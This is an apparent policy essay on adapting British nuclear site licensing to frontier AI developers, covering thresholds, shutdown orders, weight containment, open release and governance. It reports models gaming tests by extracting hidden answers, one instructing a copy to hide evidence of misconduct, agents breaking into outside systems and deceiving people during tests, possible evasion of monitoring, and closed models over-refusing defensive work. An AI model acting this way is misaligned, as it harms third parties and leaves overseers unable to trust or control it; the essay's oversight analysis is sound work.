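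In 2018, EDF used a threshold of 13 newly cracked bricks, which led to a new safety case, and an allowance of 350, which was a limit on operation.

Treating a threshold as a limit would punish the developer for discovering a danger in its own model. The opposite mistake would be just as bad, because if an agent escaped from its permitted network, the developer would only have to write another safety case and could leave the agent running in the meantime.

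Thresholds and operating limits are nevertheless connected, so when a model crosses a threshold, the new safety case may require tighter limits. If the model has become good at attacking computers, for instance, the developer might have to cut the list of 20 services to five. Thresholds are harder to apply than limits, because a developer can count an agent's connections directly but has to infer its abilities from tests.

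### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this is not how long the model can run continuously. A time horizon of 11 hours would therefore not justify letting an agent work unsupervised for 11 hours.

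The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited faults in the test or used methods the task did not allow. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the result depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
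|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the reliable range of the tests |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The top of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

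If the law imposed new duties at a time horizon of 30 hours, the model would fall below that threshold on the first estimate and above it on the other two. The regulator could fix the scoring method in advance, but neither of the simple methods is clearly right. A model that copies a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, though finding the answer may itself take a dangerous skill.

A better rule, suggested by ONR's advice on margins, would apply the duties unless the whole interval lies below the threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol would then be covered even under METR's standard method, because the top of its interval, 40 hours, is above the 30-hour threshold. This would give the developer a reason to pay for more precise tests. The rule would also cover some harmless models, which seems acceptable if the result is more testing but too harsh if it is a ban.

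METR relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication. METR said this review had not changed its conclusions, but warned that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator would need the right to see the same evidence and publish its own view.

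A model that cheats on a test may also try to get around limits on its tools. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misconduct. For operating limits, the messages between agents may therefore matter more than the number of agents.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. METR might worry more if later models showed much less of it, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. An AI regulator should be similarly cautious if the number of recorded breaches falls. It could ask the developer to stage some breaches and check whether the monitoring detects them.

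### What a shutdown order can reach

ONR can use condition 31 to shut down anything from one pump to the whole site. An AI regulator would need the same flexibility, because a developer may be able to stop some uses of a model much more easily than others.

A training run is the easiest activity to stop, because the developer can halt the computers and keep the latest saved copy of the weights. But that copy may already be dangerous, and staff could start using it the same day. An order to stop training should therefore specify what the developer may do with saved copies. It should also forbid the developer to resume the run in another data centre.

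The developer can also close a hosted service quickly, at least when it controls the computers or its contract with the cloud provider lets it switch the model off. An immediate closure could harm users, for example if a hospital relies on the model to sort urgent messages. The regulator could give such users 48 hours to switch to another system and have everyone else cut off at once. If the model was helping people to make weapons, the regulator would probably have to close the service to everyone immediately and accept the disruption.

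Internal use is harder to stop because outsiders can't easily see it. Agents may be running scheduled jobs that no employee is watching, and a data centre's electricity meter doesn't show which model is using the power. The developer would need a register of every running copy and the ability to cancel all their passwords at once. The developer might also be using the model to monitor other models, in which case shutting it down would disable a safeguard, so the shutdown plan should name a replacement.

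A shutdown order would need an exception, like the one for new models, to allow tests on isolated computers. Otherwise, the developer might never find out what went wrong. The developer would need consent before returning the model to ordinary work.

An order to the developer doesn't affect stolen or published copies of a model's weights. A customer that runs the weights on its own computers might have agreed to delete them on request, but the regulator would have to trust that it had done so or inspect its computers.

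Developers should rehearse shutdowns. Twice a year, an inspector could pick a model without warning and time how long the developer takes to find and stop every copy. If the developer promised ten minutes in its safety case and the exercise took three hours, it would have to speed up the shutdown or tighten the operating limits that depend on the shutdown's speed.

### The European Commission's powers

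Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can also ask the provider to reduce a systemic risk at EU level if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with these requests.

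The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also fine a provider that withholds information or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. Unlike British nuclear law, these provisions don't include prison sentences for individuals, but fines on that scale are more likely to influence a large developer.

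The Commission's power to restrict models is narrower than condition 31, because it concerns their supply on the EU market. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear whether the Commission could use this power to halt a training run. The Commission would also struggle to stop purely internal use, particularly by a company outside Europe. A model withdrawn from the EU market would remain available in other countries.

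The procedure can also be slower than a nuclear shutdown. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This process is better suited to a disagreement about whether a safeguard is strong enough than to an emergency such as an AI agent attacking a bank.

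The two systems differ most in what happens after a shutdown. Unlike condition 31, the AI Act has no general rule requiring a provider to get permission before bringing back a withdrawn model or releasing a slightly altered version under a new name. The Commission could write such a rule into binding commitments, but otherwise it would have to examine the new version and, if necessary, request another restriction.

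## Containing models that can be copied

A shutdown order stops only the copies of a model that the developer controls, so a licence also needs rules about who can obtain a copy. The nuclear licence has detailed rules for tracking dangerous material, but they work best for physical material that an inspector can weigh.

### The nuclear duties and their counterparts

Condition 4 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handbook allows a licensee to bring nuclear matter onto its site and store it there only under adequate arrangements. Condition 25 requires records of the amount and location of all radioactive material on the site at any time.

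Condition 5 covers nuclear matter that leaves the site. The licensee needs ONR's consent to send it anywhere in the UK except to a "relevant site", a legal category that includes other licensed sites. Radioactive waste and certain other material, such as natural uranium, are exempt from the consent rule. The licensee must record what it sent, how it packed it, who received it and when it left. It normally keeps these records for 30 years, or for 50 if the consignment is lost or stolen.

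Condition 34 requires the licensee, so far as is reasonably practicable, to contain radioactive material and make sure that no leak can occur undetected. The licensee must handle any leak under condition 7, which requires arrangements for notifying, recording, investigating and reporting incidents. ONR can specify which incidents count, and the licensee adds any others it considers necessary. If the leak causes an emergency, the licensee's plan under condition 11 applies.

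The table gives an illustrative translation to model weights.

| Condition | Question | Possible duty on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 25 | Where are the weights? | Keep them only on listed computers, with a register of every copy, including backups and partly trained versions |
| 5 | Who may receive them? | Get consent before sending them to anyone without a licence; record the version, recipient and date |
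| 34 | How would anyone notice a copy? | Limit and monitor the data leaving the listed computers |
| 7 | Who has to know? | Tell the regulator within a day of suspecting a theft, then investigate and report |
| 11 | What does the developer do next? | Cut off the intruder, warn likely victims and tell cloud companies what to look for |

### Why the translation is partial

A careful stocktake should reveal the theft of a kilogram of plutonium, but it would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the originals stay in place. The developer therefore has to notice the copying while it happens or find traces of it afterwards.

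The size of a model's file makes it a little harder to steal. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, and the computer that holds them can send out only one megabyte a second, copying the whole model through that connection would take between 11 and 12 days. That limit would still allow the computer to send more than 150 thousand-word answers every second. But a popular service runs on many computers, and a thief who controlled 100 of them could copy a different part of the file from each and finish in under three hours. An employee could also carry the whole file out of the building on a small disk.

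A nuclear store can stay locked most of the time, but a developer earns its money by connecting the weights to the internet so that the model can answer the public's questions. A duty to contain the weights "so far as is reasonably practicable" would therefore allow much exposure that no one would accept for plutonium.

Recovery is also harder to confirm for model weights than for radioactive material. When the police find a stolen radioactive source, they can check that they have all of it. A thief who hands back a disk of weights may have kept another copy, since copying them takes almost no effort.

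### Theft

Developers often depend on other companies to store or run their models, and some recent intrusions came through such suppliers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two attacks on Fireworks, which provides AI computing infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. In the second, the attackers reached its development machines through an outside cloud provider. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, says the earlier attackers in some cases reached partially created AI models. *AI #192*, by the commentator Zvi, reports that friendly hackers testing Anthropic's security got into its internal messaging system through flaws at third parties.

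Both cases show why a counterpart to condition 5 should cover suppliers, though neither shows that anyone stole a frontier model. A developer would need the regulator's consent to place its weights with a company like Fireworks, unless that company already met the regulator's security standard. The regulator could then refuse to let valuable weights go to a badly protected host, even if it had no direct power over the host.

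After a theft, condition 11 would be more useful than condition 34. The developer can't get the model back, but it knows better than anyone what the model can do. It would already have consulted the national cyber security agency when writing its emergency plan, and it could now tell the agency which kinds of attack to expect and give defenders early access to the same model. Unlike a nuclear emergency, this one has no clear end, because the copy doesn't degrade and becomes less important only as better models become available to everyone.

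### Publication

A developer that publishes a model's weights releases copies deliberately. The closest nuclear equivalent is an authorised discharge, in which an environmental permit can allow a site to release a limited amount of radioactive waste. Condition 34 doesn't prohibit such discharges. A permit to publish weights couldn't limit the number of copies, because the first person to download them can supply everyone else. The regulator could decide only which models a developer may publish, and when.

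A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection, since people who hold the weights can often reverse that training easily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

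There is still a strong case for open release. AISI notes that customers can run open models privately, adapt them and rely on them not to change, and that some safety research requires the weights. In July 2026 a group of technology companies argued in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, that open models also increase competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. Willison (2026) counts 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* and quotes the letter's warning that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

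The best example in favour of open models comes from the response to one of the year's worst incidents, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with advanced closed models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, those models' safeguards wrongly flagged the work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open models instead. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate this defensive benefit. He told reporters that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both points can be true, because Hugging Face has skilled staff that a hospital lacks. A closed developer could also have avoided the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of its model in advance.

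Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

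### Licences that permit open release

Amodei's proposal would fit a licence well. The same dangerous capabilities would trigger the tests for every developer, and any model without those capabilities could be published freely, much as natural uranium can leave a nuclear site without consent. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue that it is unable to cause serious harm, since a user could train away the safeguards or good behaviour that other kinds of safety argument depend on. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the assessed risk to decide whether a developer deploys a model freely, with safeguards or not at all, but publishing the weights mostly rules out deploying with safeguards.

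A regulator could instead require a developer to offer the model from its own servers for six months before publishing the weights, so that misuse came to light while the developer could still withdraw the model. It could also let the developer share the weights with vetted laboratories, as condition 5 lets nuclear matter move between licensed sites. Sharing the weights this way would help safety researchers but not a small business that wanted to avoid depending on a supplier.

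The regulator might also permit publication when an equally capable model was already public, since another model with the same abilities would add little danger. The new model would have to be no more capable than the public one. If each developer could publish a model slightly better than the last, a series of permissions that each looked harmless could lead to the release of a very dangerous model.

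A licence that ignored open models would be worse than any of these options, because a developer could avoid regulation by publishing its weights. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework has this gap because it reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but so far doesn't cover open ones.

### Imitation and independent development

A competitor can also obtain a capability without the weights. In distillation, it collects a model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The Trump administration has considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of stealing American research in this way, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

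The nuclear conditions have no equivalent problem, because buying electricity from a reactor doesn't enable anyone to make plutonium. A licence could require an AI developer to verify its customers and look for accounts that collect a model's answers on a large scale. This might slow imitators down, but a determined one could spread its requests over thousands of accounts, and ordinary use of a popular model also reveals a lot about what it can do.

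The first developer can't control whether a second company reaches the same capability through its own research. That company needs its own licence, but a regulator can't impose one on a company working wholly abroad. Amodei argues in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* that an American ban on using Chinese models wouldn't help either, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He instead supports controls on chip exports, which limit what a foreign developer can train.

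### How long a licence restrains a capability

If only the leading developers need licences, the restraint lasts until an unlicensed company publishes an equivalent model. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch compared models on a capability index that combines many test scores. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it measured how long it had been since the leading model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open model. The average difference in capability was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

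The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch used a lenient test, counting an open model as caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5% of the simulations Epoch used to represent uncertainty in the scores. Requiring the open model to have the higher central estimate lengthens the lag to six months. Epoch also thinks its figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that correction to Epoch's estimate would make the lag nearly eight months. According to the analysis, however, some private tests may exaggerate the gap by running open models through inferior hosting services.

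Hacking ability matters more to a regulator than average ability across many subjects. AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A later estimate from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, was 6 to 7 months. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

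These figures suggest that licensing only the leading developers would restrain a capability for roughly four to eight months. Suppose a developer could release a model on 1 January, and a foreign company working independently is four months behind. If the regulator takes two months to consent, the public has only the guarded version from 1 March to 1 May, when the foreign company publishes an unguarded one. If the regulator takes five months, the unguarded version comes first. Delay is less counterproductive if the foreign company relies on distillation, because it can't start collecting the first model's answers until that model is available.

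A few months can still be valuable. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. A regulator could use this time by requiring the developer to give hospitals, banks and software makers early access, so that they could find and fix their weaknesses before an open equivalent appeared. The lag also limits what a thief gains by stealing a model on its release day, although stealing an unreleased model would give a longer lead.

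Requiring the followers to hold a licence too would make the restraint last longer, but a threshold based on training compute might miss them. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model from January 2026, used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in training, less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. The two models are less than two points apart on Epoch's index. ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched it less than six months later.

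### Models that reached outside systems in 2026

Containment can also fail while the weights stay where they are, if a running model gains access to computers it was not meant to use. Developers disclosed several such cases in 2026, most of which happened during tests or training. The table draws mainly on the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

| Developer | What the model reached | Disclosure |
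|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face reported an intrusion in mid-July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its system was responsible |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Meta | One company | Meta, 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google, 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry |
| OpenAI | An Australian government portal for health statistics, on 18 June | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
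| Anthropic | A Philadelphia police website, on 18 July, where the model left a false tip | Anthropic, 9 October |
| Not named | Several Indian organisations | India's cyber security agency, 15 October |
| Anthropic | A software maintainer, whom the model tried to deceive during a British government test in the summer | Anthropic, 23 October |

OpenAI also said on 25 September that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it found no evidence of a compromise. The research group Transluce reported failed attacks on American and Canadian government sites, but couldn't confidently attribute the Canadian ones to OpenAI.

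According to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026), none of the Indian organisations had detected the intrusions, and the AI company told them in every case. Anthropic found its three July cases only by reviewing more than 141,000 past test runs.

### Which duties would have changed the outcome

A containment duty like condition 34 would probably have prevented some of these incidents. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that gave its model internet access, and the company that ran the test said Anthropic had disclosed the same problem a week earlier. Checking that a test computer has no outside connection takes little effort, so a developer could hardly call it impracticable. The precaution can also be effective. In October, the Canadian company Cohere was testing an open model from Alibaba when the model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing.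 The Vanguard USA's *Cohere says Alibaba Qwen3.8 tried a Beijing file upload* reports that the attempt failed because the test environment had no route out.

Licensing is less certain to have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's model. OpenAI had reduced the model's other safeguards because it believed the test environment was isolated. Under conditions 27 and 34, it would have had to explain why one barrier was enough, and a regulator might well have asked for another. But an unknown flaw can cause a barrier to fail even when both the company and the regulator considered it adequate.

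In Philadelphia, Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out tasks on real web pages, so isolation wouldn't have helped. Anthropic needed an operating limit, such as letting the model read pages but not submit forms. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that by late August, AI and cyber security companies were reconsidering how to test advanced models, including whether to put cyber tests online.

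The duty to detect leaks would have shortened several incidents, since a developer that monitors outgoing connections can notice an intrusion while it is happening. The developer's emergency plan under condition 11 would then have to let staff cut the connection at once, without relying on the model's cooperation. During the British test, Anthropic told its Mythos 5 model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began".

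AISI, a government body, was running that test, so a licence that binds only the developer would not have covered the tester. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, had already reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models attacked real people and organisations in AISI's tests. The developer could make isolation a condition of access, but the law would need to require it of official testers too.

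Condition 7 would have made the clearest difference to disclosure. Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI only after about three months, and the prime minister complained that the company had taken too long. Google's hacks became public at least 15 weeks after they happened. If Google knew about them in May, a prompt report could have led the testing company's other clients to check their own tests months earlier. The nuclear wording wouldn't guarantee prompt disclosure, because it sets no deadline and doesn't expressly require the licensee to tell the victim. An AI regulator would have to insist on a deadline and a duty to tell the victim before it approved the developer's arrangements.

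## Whether the developer is fit to hold a licence

Most duties a licence could impose, such as reporting a breach or shutting down a model, depend on staff who notice problems and managers who deal with them even when that hurts the business. British nuclear inspectors therefore assess the company as well as the site before they grant a licence.

### How a company gets a licence

According to the April 2026 guide for applicants from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a company needs a credible plan to build a reactor or another licensable installation on a suitable site before it can enter the licensing process. It must also secure control of the site for long enough, which may mean several hundred years for a power station. A government department checks the company's finances and insurance plans on ONR's behalf.

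The company can apply before it is fully competent, provided it has credible plans for building up the organisation and a core team that can deal with regulators. At this stage ONR expects complete arrangements for only eight of the 36 conditions: definitions, records, training, competence, the safety committee, safety cases, management systems and resources. The company completes the rest before ONR grants the licence or before starting the activities that need them.

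ONR can also ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the company acts as if it already held the licence. Inspectors check whether the arrangements work in practice, and the company can correct and retest them. New companies usually need the most shadow working. Finally, the company must formally confirm that it considers itself ready. If ONR refuses the licence, it gives its reasons. The company has no statutory right of appeal, but it can apply again or ask a court to review the decision.

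The last column of the table is an illustration.

| Stage | Nuclear applicant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Credible plan, core team, arrangements for the eight conditions | The same, with a plan for the models it wants to train |
| Grant | Suitable site, approved security plan, organisation ready | Secure data centres, staff who have practised stopping a model |
| First safety-related construction | Detailed safety report | Safety case for the first large training run |
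| Commissioning and operation | Arrangements for the remaining conditions | Operating limits, monitoring and a safety case for release |

A start-up could follow this order, but companies already at the frontier would be training and selling models when the law took effect. The regulator could treat their ordinary work as the trial and check, for example, whether they actually delayed a release when their draft arrangements required it. This would be better evidence than a rehearsal. But if a developer failed, millions of people might already depend on its models, so the regulator couldn't just refuse the licence and wait. It could let the existing service continue under close supervision and forbid new training runs until the company was ready.

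### The controlling mind

An applicant owned by another company must show ONR that it will be the "controlling mind", with independent authority and responsibility on the site. The parent may provide money and shared technical services, but it can't take the safety decisions.

A regulator applying this test to Google DeepMind, which belongs to Alphabet, might ask whether DeepMind's managers could refuse to put an unsafe model into Google's search engine. If they couldn't, Alphabet would be the better company to license.

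A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's operating company, a public benefit corporation, which must balance its investors' interests with a wider good. A committee of the foundation's board can halt releases. A parent's power to halt releases does little damage to the principle unless the parent can also insist on a release, which would defeat it.

Anthropic has no parent company, but its co-founders and a trust share control of it. In October 2026 it filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that the seven co-founders will cast 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a jointly owned company, and that any four of them can decide how to cast those votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board.

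The trust couldn't overrule a release on its own. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, so it would have to work through the directors. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors, and the shareholders, in practice the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

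If the founders' three directors favoured a release and the trust's three opposed it, the seventh director would decide, and the trust couldn't replace that director on its own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

None of this would stop Anthropic from passing ONR's test, since the test doesn't require an independent trust. The founders' votes also protect the company from investors who might want a faster release. But this protection depends on the judgement of a few people. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will change to staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A regulator that had judged Anthropic fit under its founders would then need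 to reassess the company.

A nuclear licensee must report any change of 5% or more in its ownership or control to ONR within ten days of learning of it. The same applies to smaller stakes that bring the right to appoint someone to the executive board.

### Competent staff and contractors

Condition 12 in the Office for Nuclear Regulation handbook lets only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" carry out duties that may affect the safety of operations. In an AI company, this condition and the training duty in condition 10 would apply to many people outside the safety team, because an engineer who edits a model's instructions or a contractor who sets up a test computer can weaken a safeguard by mistake.

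Judging who is qualified is harder for AI than for nuclear power, because universities have taught nuclear engineering for decades, while testing AI models for dangerous abilities has no comparable established training. The developer would have to define the necessary skills, and the regulator would judge whether the definition was adequate. For example, the developer might let people lead a test only after they had found hidden abilities in a practice model.

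Condition 12 also requires the licensee, where appropriate, to appoint "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations. An AI developer could similarly name the people who may start a training run, give a model new tools or approve a release. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra to the company as a whole. Under a licence with this condition, the regulator would know who was entitled to make that decision.

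A nuclear licensee can contract out much of its technical work, but it has to be an "intelligent customer", able to work out what it needs, specify it, supervise the contractor and judge the result. An AI developer might pay an outside laboratory to test whether its model helps novices to grow dangerous microbes. If the trial has too few volunteers and nobody at the developer can see that, the developer isn't an intelligent customer, however good the laboratory is.

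The licensee also needs a design authority, a designated group within the company that understands the design and the limits within which the plant is safe. The reactor's vendor may help if it passes on enough of its knowledge. An AI company that built its service on another developer's published weights would struggle to meet this requirement, because it might not know what data the model was trained on.

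A strict version of this test would disqualify every developer. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior", as Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes. The regulator would have to accept a weaker version, in which staff need to know how the model was trained, what testers found and which safeguards the safety case relies on.

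### A safety committee whose advice the regulator sees

Condition 13 requires at least one member of a licensee's nuclear safety committee to be independent of the licensee's operation. Five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. The committee can advise only at a proper meeting, so a manager cannot collect approvals by telephone. However, ONR can approve a separate procedure for urgent proposals. The licensee must tell ONR about each member's qualifications and experience, and must remove a member if ONR objects.

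The committee only advises, but if the licensee intends to reject any of its advice, it must tell ONR as soon as practicable and give its reasons. ONR may then learn of a disagreement while it can still stop the work.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power but less outside scrutiny. As of November 2025 it had four members and could halt a release or delay it until the company had added safeguards, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was to sit on the foundation's board and only observe meetings of the company's board. The other three members were also OpenAI directors. Kolter wouldn't say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Under Condition 13, the committee could still keep its records from the public but would have to let the regulator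 see them.

In October 2026 Anthropic's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan presumably knows a lot about regulated products. But condition 13 requires at least seven members who can together advise authoritatively on any matter they are likely to face. Two people who aren't known as AI researchers would probably not meet that standard, even with good staff.

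Either company could easily enlarge its committee, but making it independent would be harder. Directors have duties to the company and often own shares in it, and a new model may be worth billions of dollars to the company. An AI licence could require most committee members to have no shares in the developer and no other paid work for it. This would be stricter than the nuclear rule, which requires only one independent member.

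It isn't obvious that the committee should also have a veto. Using one would be expensive for the company, so members might save it for extreme cases. They might advise against a release more readily if someone else made the decision. But the regulator would need to hear that advice in time to act on it, and "as soon as practicable" might let a developer report a disagreement an hour before launch. An AI licence could require the developer to wait five working days after reporting a disagreement.

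### Reorganising the safety staff

Condition 36 requires the licensee to maintain adequate financial and human resources. The licensee must also classify and justify any change to its organisational structure or resources that may affect safety, much as it does for changes to plant under condition 22. ONR can halt the change. Both the licensee and ONR can compare the proposal with the "nuclear baseline", the staffing and skills that the licensee has shown it needs.

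Suppose an AI developer wants to move its 40 capability testers from a separate safety department into the product division. Under a similar condition, it would have to explain what the testers do, and who can overrule them, both before and after the move. If product managers were going to set the testers' pay, the developer would have to show how the testers could still report bad results freely. The regulator could halt the move until the developer had explained this convincingly. The same would apply if the developer wanted to replace half the testers with an AI model.

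The condition also applies to changes that improve safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the company's safety committee in 2024, which seemed to make the committee more independent. A developer could probably justify a change like that in one page.

American officials have already reviewed one reorganisation in a somewhat similar way. When OpenAI set up its new public benefit corporation in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a promise that safety and security would come before financial considerations, and made Kolter's oversight a key part of the agreements. They could do this because OpenAI wanted their consent to the new structure. They might not hear about a later decision to cut safety staff, but a counterpart to condition 36 would apply to it.

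A regulator can halt a reorganisation but can't stop staff from leaving. If most of the testers left to join a competitor, the developer would have to replace them or slow its work. It would face the same choice if its models improved faster than its staff could test them. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A licensee under condition 36 would need a plan to prevent this.

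To have adequate financial resources, a developer should have enough money to pause development. Anthropic has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Zvi quotes. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to cover these payments for two to three years without any revenue. A pause of a few months therefore looks affordable, especially since its existing models would still bring in money. The margin may be smaller, because Zvi puts the total commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company has other costs. A regulator could require every developer to do this calculation each year and show that it could survive a pause of, say, six months.

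### Nuclear liability

Before it grants a licence, ONR confirms that the government has approved the applicant's cover for claims by the public, but ONR doesn't assess the cover itself. Under the Nuclear Installations Act, the operator's liability is strict, so victims must show that an incident at the site caused their injury or loss, but not that the operator was careless. They claim against the operator even if a supplier's faulty pump caused the accident. The operator needs insurance or "other means" of paying, up to a limit set by law. Victims can claim for up to 30 years after the incident. With the government's consent, ONR can agree to postpone the start of the cover, for example until nuclear fuel arrives.

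Strict liability would help people harmed by AI because they would not have to prove that the developer was careless, when the developer would hold most of the evidence. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm. In a short essay on insurance and AI, Reddy says this is hard when a model's answers contribute to a biological attack through several intermediate steps. Reddy suggests transparency requirements, so that courts can reconstruct what happened, and legal presumptions in the victim's favour. For example, if the attacker had asked the model for relevant help and received it, a court could presume that the model contributed unless the developer proved otherwise.

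Putting all the liability on an AI developer would be less fair than putting it all on a nuclear operator, because the operator controls its site. If a bank gave an AI agent access to its customers' accounts and ignored the developer's safety instructions, the developer would have to compensate the customers for any losses. The developer should at least be able to recover the money from the bank. A developer that had published a model's weights would have no contract with most users and could remain liable for incidents long after it had stopped using the model.

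The law could let AI developers postpone their cover too, but they should not be able to wait until release. A model can break into another company's computers during training, so the cover should start when the model first gets tools that could affect outsiders.

### Whether insurers could price the risk

Reddy describes how insurance improved nuclear safety in the United States under the Price-Anderson Act. Operators had to buy as much private insurance as they could get, and insurers formed a pool to provide it. The pool sent engineers to inspect plants and based premiums partly on what they found. Each operator also had to contribute after a major accident at any plant, which gave operators a reason to watch one another. The government backed the scheme for losses that exceeded the pool. The essay explains how insurance could have made plants safer, but it gives no accident figures and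 doesn't measure how much insurance helped.

Insurers could inspect AI developers too, but Reddy doubts they could calculate premiums yet, partly because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. An insurer needs $10 million a year just to cover expected claims if the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss is 1 in 1,000, but $100,000 if the chance is 1 in 100,000. An insurer that can't tell which figure is right will charge a safe company far too much, or refuse to insure anyone.

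Insurers are already cautious about AI. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies across 49 American states. Some policies that do cover AI apply only to a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer can't explain. These policies are mostly for ordinary businesses, so they are only indirect evidence about cover for frontier developers.

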